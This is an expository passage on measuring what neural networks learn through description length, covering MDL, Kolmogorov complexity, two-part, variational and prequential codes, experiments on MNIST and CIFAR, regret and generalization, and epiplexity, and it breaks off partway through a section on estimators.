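# Measuring how much a trained model has learned with description length and compression

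## Description length and the codes used to measure it

Description length, or codelength, is the number of bits needed to transmit some data, including any information the receiver needs about the model that encodes them. It is the central quantity in the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a method of statistical inference that ranks explanations of data by how much they compress the data. The principle goes back to *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978), which proposed choosing the model of a time series that lets a person write the observed sequence in the fewest digits.

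Machine-learning researchers use description length to measure how much a neural network has learned. A network that has found regularities in its data can encode those data in fewer bits than one that has found none, so learning can be measured in bits saved. Developers and regulators want to track the growth of a model's capabilities without guessing in advance which tests to run, and such a measure might let them do so. It might also help check a developer's claim that dangerous or private knowledge has been removed from a model. Whether it is good enough for either use depends heavily on which bits are counted and how.

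### Prediction as compression

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) begins with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly contain the whole string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. Its next digit can't be predicted with certainty, but the string can still be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits because knowing the proportions makes the digits a little less surprising on average.

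To see how surprise turns into bits, take four possible outcomes. If they are equally likely, the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11 serve well, at two bits each. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 do better, averaging 1.75 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one ends. In both codes an outcome with probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, and the rule is general. The codeword lengths L(z) of any such code satisfy the Kraft inequality,

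$$\sum_z 2^{-L(z)} \le 1,$$

which means that every code implies a probability distribution, and every distribution yields a code. Shortening one codeword forces others to lengthen, just as raising one probability lowers others. Lengths of −log₂ *p* are rarely whole numbers, but if the sender encodes a long sequence as a single message the rounding adds at most one bit in total, and the literature ignores it.

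A neural network that classifies images or text outputs a probability for every possible label *y* of an input *x*. The cost of *n* labels is therefore

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is exactly the cross-entropy loss that standard training minimizes, as Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out. For a language model the label is the next token of text, and nothing else changes. A network that gives the right label a probability of one half spends one bit on it; at 99 percent it spends about 0.014 bits, and at 1 percent about 6.6. (Training software usually reports the loss in nats, based on natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits.)

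If the data come from a distribution P and the code is based on a different distribution Q, the average code length per item is the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q). The entropy is the shortest average length any code can achieve, and the divergence is the average number of extra bits needed from using Q instead of P. Learning lowers the divergence but not the entropy.

Data is very unlikely to compress well by luck. There are only 2^m binary strings of length m, so short codewords are scarce. Under any code that the sender and receiver fix beforehand, at most one string in 2^k is shortened by more than k bits. Grünwald calculates that a string of coin tosses has less than a one in a million chance of being shortened by more than 20 bits. This limit holds only if the code is fixed before anyone sees the string, since someone who has seen it can design a code in which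 its codeword is "1". A trained network is a code designed after the data was seen, so the description length has to include the bits needed to describe the network itself.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general way to include the model is to let the message be a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a fixed universal computer *U* print *x* and halt:

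$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at this idea in the 1960s. Any regularity that a computer can exploit shortens the program, even if it doesn't look like a statistical pattern. For example, the first million digits of π seem to have no pattern, but a short program can print them all.

No algorithm computes K. If one did, a short program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the complexity computed for the string. Brute-force search over programs also fails, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them all.

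The length of any program that prints *x* is an upper bound on K(x). Lower bounds for particular strings are harder to prove. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite Chaitin's theorem that for any given formal system there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove, for any specific string, that its complexity exceeds L. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, even though nearly all long strings have a complexity close to their own length.

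K also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the complexities of every string differ by at most C, because a program in one language will run in the other once an interpreter precedes it. This bound is enough for theorems about ever longer strings, but it may not help with a single measured number. If the interpreter takes 50,000 bits, a string with a complexity of 410 bits in one language could have a complexity of 50,000 in another, and a language with a built-in command for that string would reduce it to almost nothing. Comparisons within one language are safer, though a lead of a few hundred bits can still reverse in a different language. Grünwald says the idealized theory is not practically applicable because K is uncomputable and, for small samples, depends on the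 choice of language.

For neural networks, the training recipe takes the place of the programming language. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a learning algorithm can have arbitrary prior knowledge of the task among its primitives, which changes how many bits it takes to describe a model. A convolutional network starts with an advantage on photographs because its architecture assumes that a shape is the same wherever it appears in an image. A network already trained on much of the web starts with a very large advantage on English. Any figure for "bits learned" is relative to the starting point, so figures with different starting points are hard to compare.

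### Three messages from a sender to a receiver

Practical MDL uses restricted codes whose lengths can be calculated, instead of arbitrary programs. In the usual setting, a sender has a set of inputs and their labels, a receiver has only the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels. Without a model, a uniform code uses log₂ *k* bits per label when there are *k* classes, so the baseline for *n* labels is *n* log₂ *k* bits.

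A two-part code sends the model, then the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L(θ) for the number of bits needed to send them. The sender and receiver share the inputs, the architecture and a code for weights, but the receiver does not need to know how the sender trained the network. The weights take the same number of bits however many labels are sent, while each label adds more bits, so the best model depends on the amount of data. For example, a model that takes 300 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per label is better only when there are more than 600 labels. Marty and colleagues use this dependence to explain why networks rely on crude features when examples are few.

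L(θ) is hard to define because weights are real numbers, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The logarithm of a probability density can't be used instead. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review, warns that a density at a point is not a probability, so a two-part code has to state a finite precision. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to describe before any labels are sent. Rounding the weights to fewer bits shortens the description but makes the predictions worse. Choosing a precision also leaves open which code to use for the rounded values, and Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another.

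In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, found a way to let the data settle the precision. They observed that weight decay, the common practice of penalizing large weights, already amounts to a crude two-part code, in which the cost of a weight grows with its square. But that code gives all weights the same fine precision, "a terrible waste of bits" when many of them could be well off their values without hurting the predictions. So they replaced each weight by a probability distribution. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training gives the sender a new distribution β, broad for the weights that matter little. The resulting variational code has the length

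$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big].$$

The divergence term comes from the "bits back" argument, which *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits first to Chris Wallace in 1990. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw a value *w* for each weight from β, and sends it to within a small tolerance *t* in a code based on the prior α. This takes −log₂ *t* − log₂ α(*w*) bits. The sender then sends the labels. The receiver, who now has both the inputs and the labels, can run the same learning algorithm to obtain the same β, and can use β and *w* to work out which random bits the sender used. There are −log₂ *t* − log₂ β(*w*) of those bits, and they are subtracted from the message length because they could have carried some other message. The tolerance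 cancels, leaving log₂ β(*w*) − log₂ α(*w*), whose average over draws from β is KL(β‖α).

The number of bits is easy to calculate for Gaussian distributions. A weight whose distribution is the same after training as under the prior adds no bits. One that training narrows to a hundredth of the prior's width, around the same mean, adds about 5.9 bits. Besides the inputs and the architecture, the sender and receiver must now share the prior and the learning algorithm, which the receiver needs to recover the random bits used to choose the weights. The message length also depends on the set of distributions from which β is chosen. These are usually independent Gaussians, one per weight, and the message is longer than necessary when they approximate the ideal distribution badly.

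A prequential code does not send the model's weights. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the name, short for "predictive sequential", and the standard reference is his *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he traces the idea to earlier work on calibrated probability forecasts, such as weather forecasts, in which a forecaster states a probability, sees what happens, and forecasts again. The advantage, he explains in *Prequential Analysis* (2008), is that no observation contributes to its own forecast. According to Grünwald, Rissanen brought codes of this type into MDL, also in 1984.

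Sender and receiver begin with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the first label using that network's prediction, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their copies on this label in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The sender encodes the second label with the updated network, and they go on like this to the end. With θ<sub>i−1</sub> for the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples, the length is

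$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The prequential code length is the area under the loss curve when each example is scored before the network trains on it. Retraining after every label takes a lot of compute, so researchers generally send the labels in blocks and retrain after each block.

The receiver ends up with the trained network without being sent it. This requires the sender and receiver to share nearly everything else in advance. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs, the architecture, the initial weights, and the optimizer with its settings. Blier and Ollivier add a random seed, so that both sides make the same random choices during training, and an explicit rule for when to stop. The codelength includes none of this. If the shared starting point is a pretrained language model, the codelength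 leaves out a very large amount of knowledge.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) names the variational and prequential codes as the two standard ways to compute codelengths for deep networks. The choice of code hardly matters for simple statistical models. Blier and Ollivier cite a classical result that, for a model with *d* well-behaved parameters and data drawn from that model, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach *n*H + (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits, up to a constant, where *n* is the number of examples and H is the entropy per label. At 1,000 examples, the second term is about five bits per parameter. Deep networks usually meet none of the theorem's conditions, and the codes can give them very different codelengths on the same data.

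### One loss curve and three differences

In an invented example of how researchers use a prequential codelength, a network learns to sort texts into four categories from 1,000 labeled examples. A uniform code uses 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in all. The sender transmits the labels in four blocks, and after each block the sender and receiver both retrain the network from its initial weights on all the labels sent so far.

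| Labels in block | Labels the network has trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.6 | 360 |
| **1,000** | | | **910** |

The message is 1,090 bits shorter than the uniform one, and sending the weights requires no extra bits. But its length, 910 bits, is not yet a measure of learning, because it includes the unpredictability of the labels. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected prequential codelength into the entropy of the data and the accumulated divergence between the true distribution and the model's predictions. The entropy part keeps growing at the same rate long after the network has stopped improving.

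The remedy is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode 1,000 labels with a model that has finished learning, and more than one model could be used for this. Suppose the final network, trained on all the labels, has a loss of 0.3 bits per label on its training examples and 0.5 on fresh test examples, while the best network of this architecture would reach 0.4 on fresh examples.

Subtracting 1,000 times the final training loss leaves 610 bits, which Yang and colleagues call the prequential regret. Subtracting 1,000 times the final test loss leaves 410 bits, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call the excess description length (EDL) in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Subtracting 1,000 times the best attainable loss leaves 510 bits, the surplus description length (SDL), which Donoway and colleagues attribute to Whitney and colleagues (2021).

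The 200-bit difference between regret and EDL is 1,000 times the gap between test loss and training loss, so it reflects how much better the network predicts labels it has seen than labels it has not. The 100-bit difference between EDL and SDL reflects how much better the best network could do than this one. SDL is the hardest of the three to obtain in practice because the best attainable loss is usually unknown.

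All three numbers depend on the whole training run, not only on the final network. If the two sides had waited until label 400 to start training, the first 400 labels would have taken 800 bits instead of the 550 in the table. The final network would be the same, since it trains on the same 1,000 labels from the same initial weights, but each difference would be 250 bits larger.

Blier and Ollivier interpret the first difference as the amount of information that the trained weights contain about the data. This is a natural heuristic, since a receiver without the weights needs 910 bits and a receiver with them needs 300. Qiu and colleagues object that the subtraction does not come with a working code, so there is no 610-bit message from which a receiver could rebuild the network. Finzi and colleagues add that both terms are upper bounds on the corresponding Kolmogorov complexities, and the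 difference of two upper bounds need not bound anything. Yang and colleagues note that every bit of a prequential message encodes a label, so although the message must contain the information about the weights, no part of it is set aside for that information.

### Four things that "learned" can mean

The simplest meaning of "how much the network has learned" is the number of bits its weights hold about its training set, including noise and coincidences. If the 1,000 labels in the example were random, a large enough network could still memorize them all. Encoding them would take 2,000 bits, because the network could only guess the labels in each new block. Its final training loss would be zero, so its regret would be 2,000 bits. This is a sensible measure for questions about privacy or copyrighted text, because the labels can be recovered from the weights.

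For most other questions it is the wrong answer, because such a network has learned nothing that helps with the next example. Its test loss would still be 2 bits per label and its EDL would be zero. EDL and SDL are meant to capture general structure, meaning regularities that also hold for fresh data from the same source. Finzi and colleagues try to measure the same thing for whole training corpora with epiplexity, the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. As they note, epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, regardless of how useful that structure is for a particular later task, so a thousand bits about chess count the same as a thousand bits about chemistry.

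Researchers often want to know how much a model has learned about one task or one fact, rather than in total. Knowing which of 200 countries a person was born in takes at most 7.6 bits. Gaining or losing those bits would not visibly change any total for a large model, so a measure has to target them, for instance by encoding only the answers to questions on that subject and comparing the code length with and without the model.

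Capability, finally, is what a model can do, and its natural measure is success at tasks. A model's capability need not match its EDL. Suppose the example used a pretrained model that predicts the categories at 0.5 bits per label from the start and never improves. Encoding the labels would take 500 bits, and the model would do the task as well as the network with an EDL of 410 bits, but its own EDL would be zero because EDL measures only what a training run added. Evaluators worry more about capabilities that a model has but doesn't show. Donoway and colleagues note that such a latent capability may look the same as an absent one if one compares only what models do without further training, and that a small amount of fine-tuning may then be enough to bring it out.

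A measure for capability monitoring would have to rise when dangerous abilities grow, preferably before they show in behavior, and stay the same when a model only memorizes more text. It would also have to be comparable between checkpoints and between models with different architectures and starting points. The constant by which description lengths can differ between programming languages matters in these comparisons.

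Verifying unlearning requires a narrower measure that concerns the forget set, the data or facts that the developer meant to remove. It also requires a standard of success. The usual standard is a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without that material, because even such a model will guess some of the facts from general knowledge. If the original model's weights help encode the forget set in far fewer bits than the retrained reference needs, that is strong evidence that the knowledge is still there. But because codelengths are upper bounds, the lack of such a saving could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the code failed to use it.

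## Compressing the labels of MNIST and CIFAR

In 2018 it was unclear whether large neural networks compress their training data. The weights of an image classifier take far more bits to write down than the labels it predicts, and such a network can memorize random labels, which no code can shorten. Blier and Ollivier tested this on two standard collections of small images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Sending the labels with a uniform code takes 199 kilobits (kbits, thousands of bits) for MNIST and 166 kbits for CIFAR-10.

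The prequential code encodes the labels in blocks. For CIFAR-10, the sender transmits the first 10 labels with the uniform code. Sender and receiver both train a network on those 10 examples, and the sender uses it to encode the next 10 labels. They retrain on all 20 examples to encode the next 20 labels, and the training set keeps doubling until a network trained on 40,960 examples encodes the last 9,040 labels. The total codelength is the sum of the codelengths of the blocks.

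The table compares the results with those of other codes. The two-part figures are lower bounds because they count the weights but not the labels.

| Code | MNIST, kbits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kbits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | > 8,600 | 98.4% | > 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | > 400 | 98.4% | > 14,000 | 93.3% |
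| Two-part, few trainable dimensions | > 9.28 | 90% | > 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

On MNIST, a network with eight convolutional layers gave the best prequential code. The code was 0.021 times as long as the uniform code, or about 0.07 bits per label. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network, a VGG, reached a ratio of 0.27. So a network with millions of weights can compress 50,000 labels if the sender doesn't have to transmit the weights.

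The 45.3 kbits include bits wasted early on, when the large network has trained on only a few hundred photographs. It overfits, and its confident mistakes take more bits than guessing would. It beat the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for the bits it had already lost. Blier and Ollivier then let the sender pick the best of four predictors for each block, from uniform guessing up to the VGG network, which cut the total to 34.6 kbits. The final network was just as accurate as before, so about a quarter of the original codelength did not reflect what that network had learned.

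### Random labels and the variational code

Blier and Ollivier also trained a small network on MNIST to minimize the length of its variational code. With the true labels, the code became shorter than the uniform code, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, its length settled at that of the uniform code, which no other code could have improved on, and the part describing the weights shrank to nothing.

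They conclude that no learning occurs on random labels. This is true of the variational network, because its training penalizes every bit of information in the weights. The same network memorizes the random labels when trained in the ordinary way, without this penalty.

On the true labels, the variational code was about six times as long as the prequential code for MNIST and twice as long for CIFAR-10. (The paper's main table gives the length of the variational code for MNIST as 22.2 kbits instead of 24.1, which hardly changes the comparison.) This was surprising because variational training directly minimizes the code length, while the networks behind the prequential code were not trained to do so.

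The variational codelength equals the codelength under exact Bayesian inference plus a penalty for how far the trained distribution over the weights is from the exact posterior. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the variational code may be long because the optimizer missed the best distribution, or because the family of independent Gaussians doesn't contain a good one. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the prequential code, but nobody can check this because the exact code is intractable. They tried several priors with similar results, so they doubt that the choice of prior is the cause.

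A later theorem supports the suspicion about independent Gaussians. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that as certain networks become wider, the predictions of the best such distribution approach those of the prior, as though the network had seen no data. The optimal number of bits for describing the weights stays below a fixed limit at any width, and spreading a fixed number of bits over more units has less and less effect on the output. This fits Blier and Ollivier's observation that small networks gave the best variational codes. But they used ReLU activations, which lack a symmetry the proof requires, and Coker and colleagues give a counterexample for ReLU. The theorem's bounds are also too loose to apply at ordinary widths. The gap therefore remains only partly explained, and a long variational code is weak evidence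 that a network has learned little.

### Regret and the generalization gap

A short codelength shows that a network has found structure in its labels. In 2026, Yang and colleagues looked for a relation between codelength and performance on new images. They compared the prequential regret with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on test images and on training images.

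They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a subset of 15,000 images. The networks were ResNets, a standard convolutional design, with three depths and various batch sizes, weight decays and random seeds. They sent the labels in up to 40 blocks, each enlarging the training set by about 14 percent. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85 percent, the Pearson correlation between regret and the gap was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. An estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error rate.

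That estimate was a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues took its scores from *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), for which Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues had trained their own 540 networks with the same settings. The best measure in that paper adds the information that a network's internal representations retain about the images, and it reached 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for error. Regret's rank correlation with the gap in loss is only slightly higher than that measure's, at 0.88 compared with 0.86.

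Part of the correlation also follows from the definition of regret, because regret per label is the excess description length per label plus the gap in loss. The last block holds about 1,800 of the 15,000 labels, and the network that encodes it has trained on all the others, so its loss on that block is very nearly a test loss. Yang and colleagues stress that regret needs no separate test set, but this is true only because every label serves as test data once before the network trains on it. A natural control would be the loss on the last block minus the final training loss, with the other 39 blocks left out. Their comparison does not include this control, so it is unclear how much computing the full description length adds.

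Networks with more regret generalized worse, which complicates using regret to measure how much a network has learned. Regret is large when a network learns slowly, so that it predicts many labels badly before it has seen them, and when it memorizes, so that its final training loss is far below its loss on new data. Higher regret could therefore mean that a model has learned more structure or that it has memorized more noise, and regret alone can't distinguish the two.

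### A theorem with a condition, and an empty bound

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to treat regret as the size of a model. Let X be the training images, Y their labels, θ the trained weights and R the regret. If training is deterministic, their theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; H(\theta \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_{\text{preq}})\big].$$

The first term on the right is the average number of bits needed to describe the trained weights to a receiver who has the images. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the labels with the prequential predictions Q<sub>preq</sub> instead of the true label distribution P. When training involves randomness, the first term becomes the information the weights carry about the labels.

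The theorem requires the final network to fit its training labels well. The probability that the network assigns to the whole set of training labels must be at least as high as the probability that an ideal observer would assign them after seeing the images and the weights and working backward through the training procedure. Yang and colleagues think this condition is typically met, because many different sets of labels should lead to the same weights. That seems implausible for deterministic training at ordinary numerical precision, because changing one label changes the gradients, and almost any such change will alter some digit of some weight. The observer could then identify the labels with certainty, and the condition would hold only if the network assigned them a probability of exactly one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the condition directly and that strong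 memorization breaks it.

The theorem's description length also uses an unusual code, which gives short codewords to the weights that training is likely to produce from these images under the *true* distribution of labels, so the code already contains the right answers. If the images determined their labels completely, deterministic training could produce only one set of weights, and H(θ | X) would be zero however much the network had learned.

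Underfitting also violates the condition, as a second experiment showed. Yang and colleagues trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found similarly strong correlations. But three runs had negative regret, which makes no sense as a description length. Excessive weight decay had kept these networks below 25 percent accuracy even on their own training data. Each final network encoded the labels less well than the sequence of earlier networks had before training on them, so the subtraction removed more bits than the message contained.

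From the theorem they derive a bound on test errors, and CIFAR-sized numbers show how much it excludes. Take 60,000 labeled images and split them at random into *m* = 50,000 for training and *n* = 10,000 for testing. The bound rules out a number of test errors if a random split would produce such a lopsided division of errors with a probability below

$$\beta = \frac{\delta}{2\binom{m+n}{m}} \, 2^{-2\,\mathbb{E}[R]/\delta},$$

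where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The binomial coefficient is there because the description has to specify which images were in the training set, and this takes about 39,000 bits. Now imagine the worst possible network, with no errors in training and 10,000 in testing. The probability that a random split puts all 10,000 errors in the test set is one divided by the same binomial coefficient. That is always above β, even when the regret is zero. The bound therefore permits a test error of 100 percent, and since the coefficient cancels for any *m* and *n*, a larger dataset doesn't help. Their version for randomized training has the same term and permits the same outcome when the training error is zero.

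A more familiar bound, which Qiu and colleagues use, would give a stronger result, but it doesn't apply to Blier and Ollivier's code. It limits the gap in error rate to about √(L ln 2 / 2*n*), where L is the length of a code for the model and *n* is now the number of training examples. For 45.3 kbits and 50,000 examples the limit would be 0.56, enough to rule out guessing, which has a 90 percent error rate. However, the bound requires a code that works without the training images, and the receiver needs those images to decode Blier and Ollivier's message. The evidence that regret tracks generalization is therefore the correlation, with the reservations above.

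### The training recipe and its cost

A prequential codelength depends on the training procedure as well as the network. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) added three techniques to the training of one CIFAR-10 network, and its codelength fell from 46.7 to 33.6 kbits (their figures are converted from nats). Their shortest code for CIFAR-10 took 31.9 kbits, 30 percent less than Blier and Ollivier's 45.3, though the error rate of the final network improved only from 6.7 to 5.8 percent. Changing optimizers between two models could change the codelength by this much without a comparable change in what the models can do.

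Smaller blocks give shorter messages but need more training runs. With doubling blocks, a network trained on 20,480 photographs encodes the next 20,480 labels, two-fifths of the CIFAR-10 set, without learning from any of them along the way. If each network starts afresh and makes the same number of passes through its data, doubling blocks require about 2.6 times the computation of one ordinary run, and 40 blocks that grow by 14 percent require about eight times. Yang and colleagues saved time by starting each network from the previous one and training the early ones more briefly. Even so, a typical CIFAR-10 run took 6 to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and all 540 runs took several thousand hours.

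The order of the data matters most at the beginning, when the predictions depend on only a handful of examples. Marty and colleagues therefore average ten runs on different random subsets for each training set of up to 500 examples, and three runs for each larger one.

To reduce computation, Bornschein and colleagues trained the network in a single continuous run, scoring each new batch of labels just before training on it. To keep the network from forgetting, they also trained it on old examples from several "replay streams", which are pointers that move through the data in order and jump back to the start at random. The jump probability is chosen so that all past examples come up about equally often. Reading the data this way avoids holding a large dataset in memory. They also used forward calibration, which uses each new batch to adjust one number that controls how confident the predictions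 are. This prevents the overconfidence that lengthens the code when a network has seen little data.

This method gave shorter codes than retraining in blocks over a wide range of computing budgets. The best CIFAR-10 run used no more computation than the best ordinary training run in the same study. The method also scaled to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and reduced the codelength for a common network from 4.8 to 3.2 million bits. On CIFAR-100, retraining from scratch still gave shorter codes when computation was plentiful. A network that continues from earlier training often generalizes less well than one that starts fresh on the same data, and Bornschein and colleagues know of no reliable remedy. Yang and colleagues' networks also continued from earlier training, so the same effect may be present in their regrets.

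Even a perfectly computed codelength would reward fast learning, which is not the same as final ability. In one of Bornschein and colleagues' demonstrations, each image superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and the label depended only on the red one. After 100,000 examples, networks that saw all three colors did about as well on new images as networks that saw only red. But the red-only network had a codelength about 430 bits shorter, because the others needed hundreds of extra bits for the first 2,000 or so examples, while they learned to ignore the green and blue digits. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) raises the same difficulty for Bayesian codelengths. These measure how probable the training data were under the prior, but a person choosing between trained models wants to know how well each will predict future data.

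### Predicting which feature a network will use

Sensitivity to early learning is an advantage when predicting what a network will learn from a given amount of data. In March 2026 Marty and colleagues used prequential codelengths to predict when networks would switch from one feature to another. The networks were trained to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. Each image also had a color that matched the label more often than not. Some versions added a column of pixels with one of many fixed patterns, which helped to predict the label but took many examples to learn.

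For each feature, they made a version of the data in which only that feature was informative, and trained networks on increasing amounts of it. The area between the loss curve and its final level gave the number of bits needed to learn the feature. They then measured how many bits per label a network using only that feature would need on the original data. A feature's two-part codelength is the bits needed to learn it plus the bits needed to encode all the training labels with it. Networks are predicted to switch from one feature to another at the training-set size where the two codelengths are equal. To find the actual switch, they trained new networks on the original data at many sizes, then scrambled one feature at a time in the test images to see which reduced accuracy most.

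Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. Networks relied on color when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the version with pixel patterns, they switched from shape to the patterns with still more examples, and this switch came later when there were more patterns to memorize. More data therefore made these networks less reliable, because the patterns would be useless on images from another source.

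This is stronger evidence than the correlation with the generalization gap, because the codelengths come from separate training runs and predict a specific change in behavior. It also concerns particular knowledge instead of the total, as monitoring a model for one dangerous skill would require. But the researchers had to name the candidate features in advance and build a dataset that isolated each one. Each point on a loss curve required training another network from scratch, so they used only networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their method also assumes that a network uses one feature or the other, but the real networks shifted gradually and used both around the switching point.

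## Measuring the structure a model extracts in pretraining

Marty and colleagues could isolate each feature because they had built the dataset. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text on every subject, often trillions of tokens. Developers can't isolate each feature in that text. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures all the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from a dataset, so it doesn't require a list of features.

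### A two-part code with a time limit

The definition takes the two-part code and replaces network weights with programs. Let X be a whole dataset of *n* bits, drawn from some random source. A candidate program P must be able to calculate the probability of any such dataset, and to generate random datasets with those probabilities, within T steps. Among these programs, take the one with the shortest total description on average:

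$$P^\star = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\ \big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\}.$$

The length of this program, |P*|, is the epiplexity S<sub>T</sub>(X). The other term, E[−log₂ P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy H<sub>T</sub>(X), which measures how much of the data looks random to an observer with this much time. Both are small for a string that only repeats 01. For *n* coin tosses, the best program gives all strings the same probability. This program is very short, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is *n* bits.

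The time limit matters for data that only look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of *k* bits into *n* bits that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from coin tosses. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.) If the generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits, because the seed determines everything else. The Kolmogorov complexity is hardly larger, since a program can contain the seed and the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time,

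$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H \le n + c, \qquad S \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where *c* is a constant and ε is the advantage that the best test has over guessing, which is tiny for a good generator. Nearly all of the million bits therefore count as random and almost none as structure. The proof relies on the fact that a fast program that predicted the output better than chance would itself be a test that could tell it from coin tosses.

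Shuffling the pixels of animal photographs has a similar effect. A model could still learn how common each brightness is, but that takes few bits, and there are no shapes left to learn. The shuffled pictures have high entropy and low epiplexity.

The theory establishes much less about data with a lot of structure. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Logarithmic growth is very slow, and the proof doesn't identify any particular source. The claim that text contains far more structure is based on experiments.

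### What AlphaZero learned from the rules

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2018, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is a short program, but the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. Measured by Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, those parameters contain almost no information, because a deterministic computation cannot raise entropy and can raise Kolmogorov complexity only by about the length of its program. A receiver with unlimited time could recreate the weights exactly from the rules, the algorithm and a random seed.

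A receiver who has less time than the self-play run took can't use that message. The best program within that time limit has to contain some of the results of self-play, such as what the pieces are worth in different positions. With vastly more time, the epiplexity becomes small again, because a short program that searches every continuation plays perfect chess. So the amount of structure depends on how much computing time the observer has. Similarly, *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) argues that simulated market crises can teach a risk model a great deal, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

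Finzi and colleagues measured the epiplexity of structure created by computation in elementary cellular automata, not in AlphaZero. These automata are rows of black and white cells that all update at once. An eight-bit table sets each cell's new color based on its own color and those of its two neighbors. The researchers trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. All three rules have equally short descriptions, so the length of the generating program does not determine how much structure a network finds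 in the output.

### Two estimators

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks and describe each network by the training run that produced it. Their simpler estimator is the area under the loss curve above the final loss:

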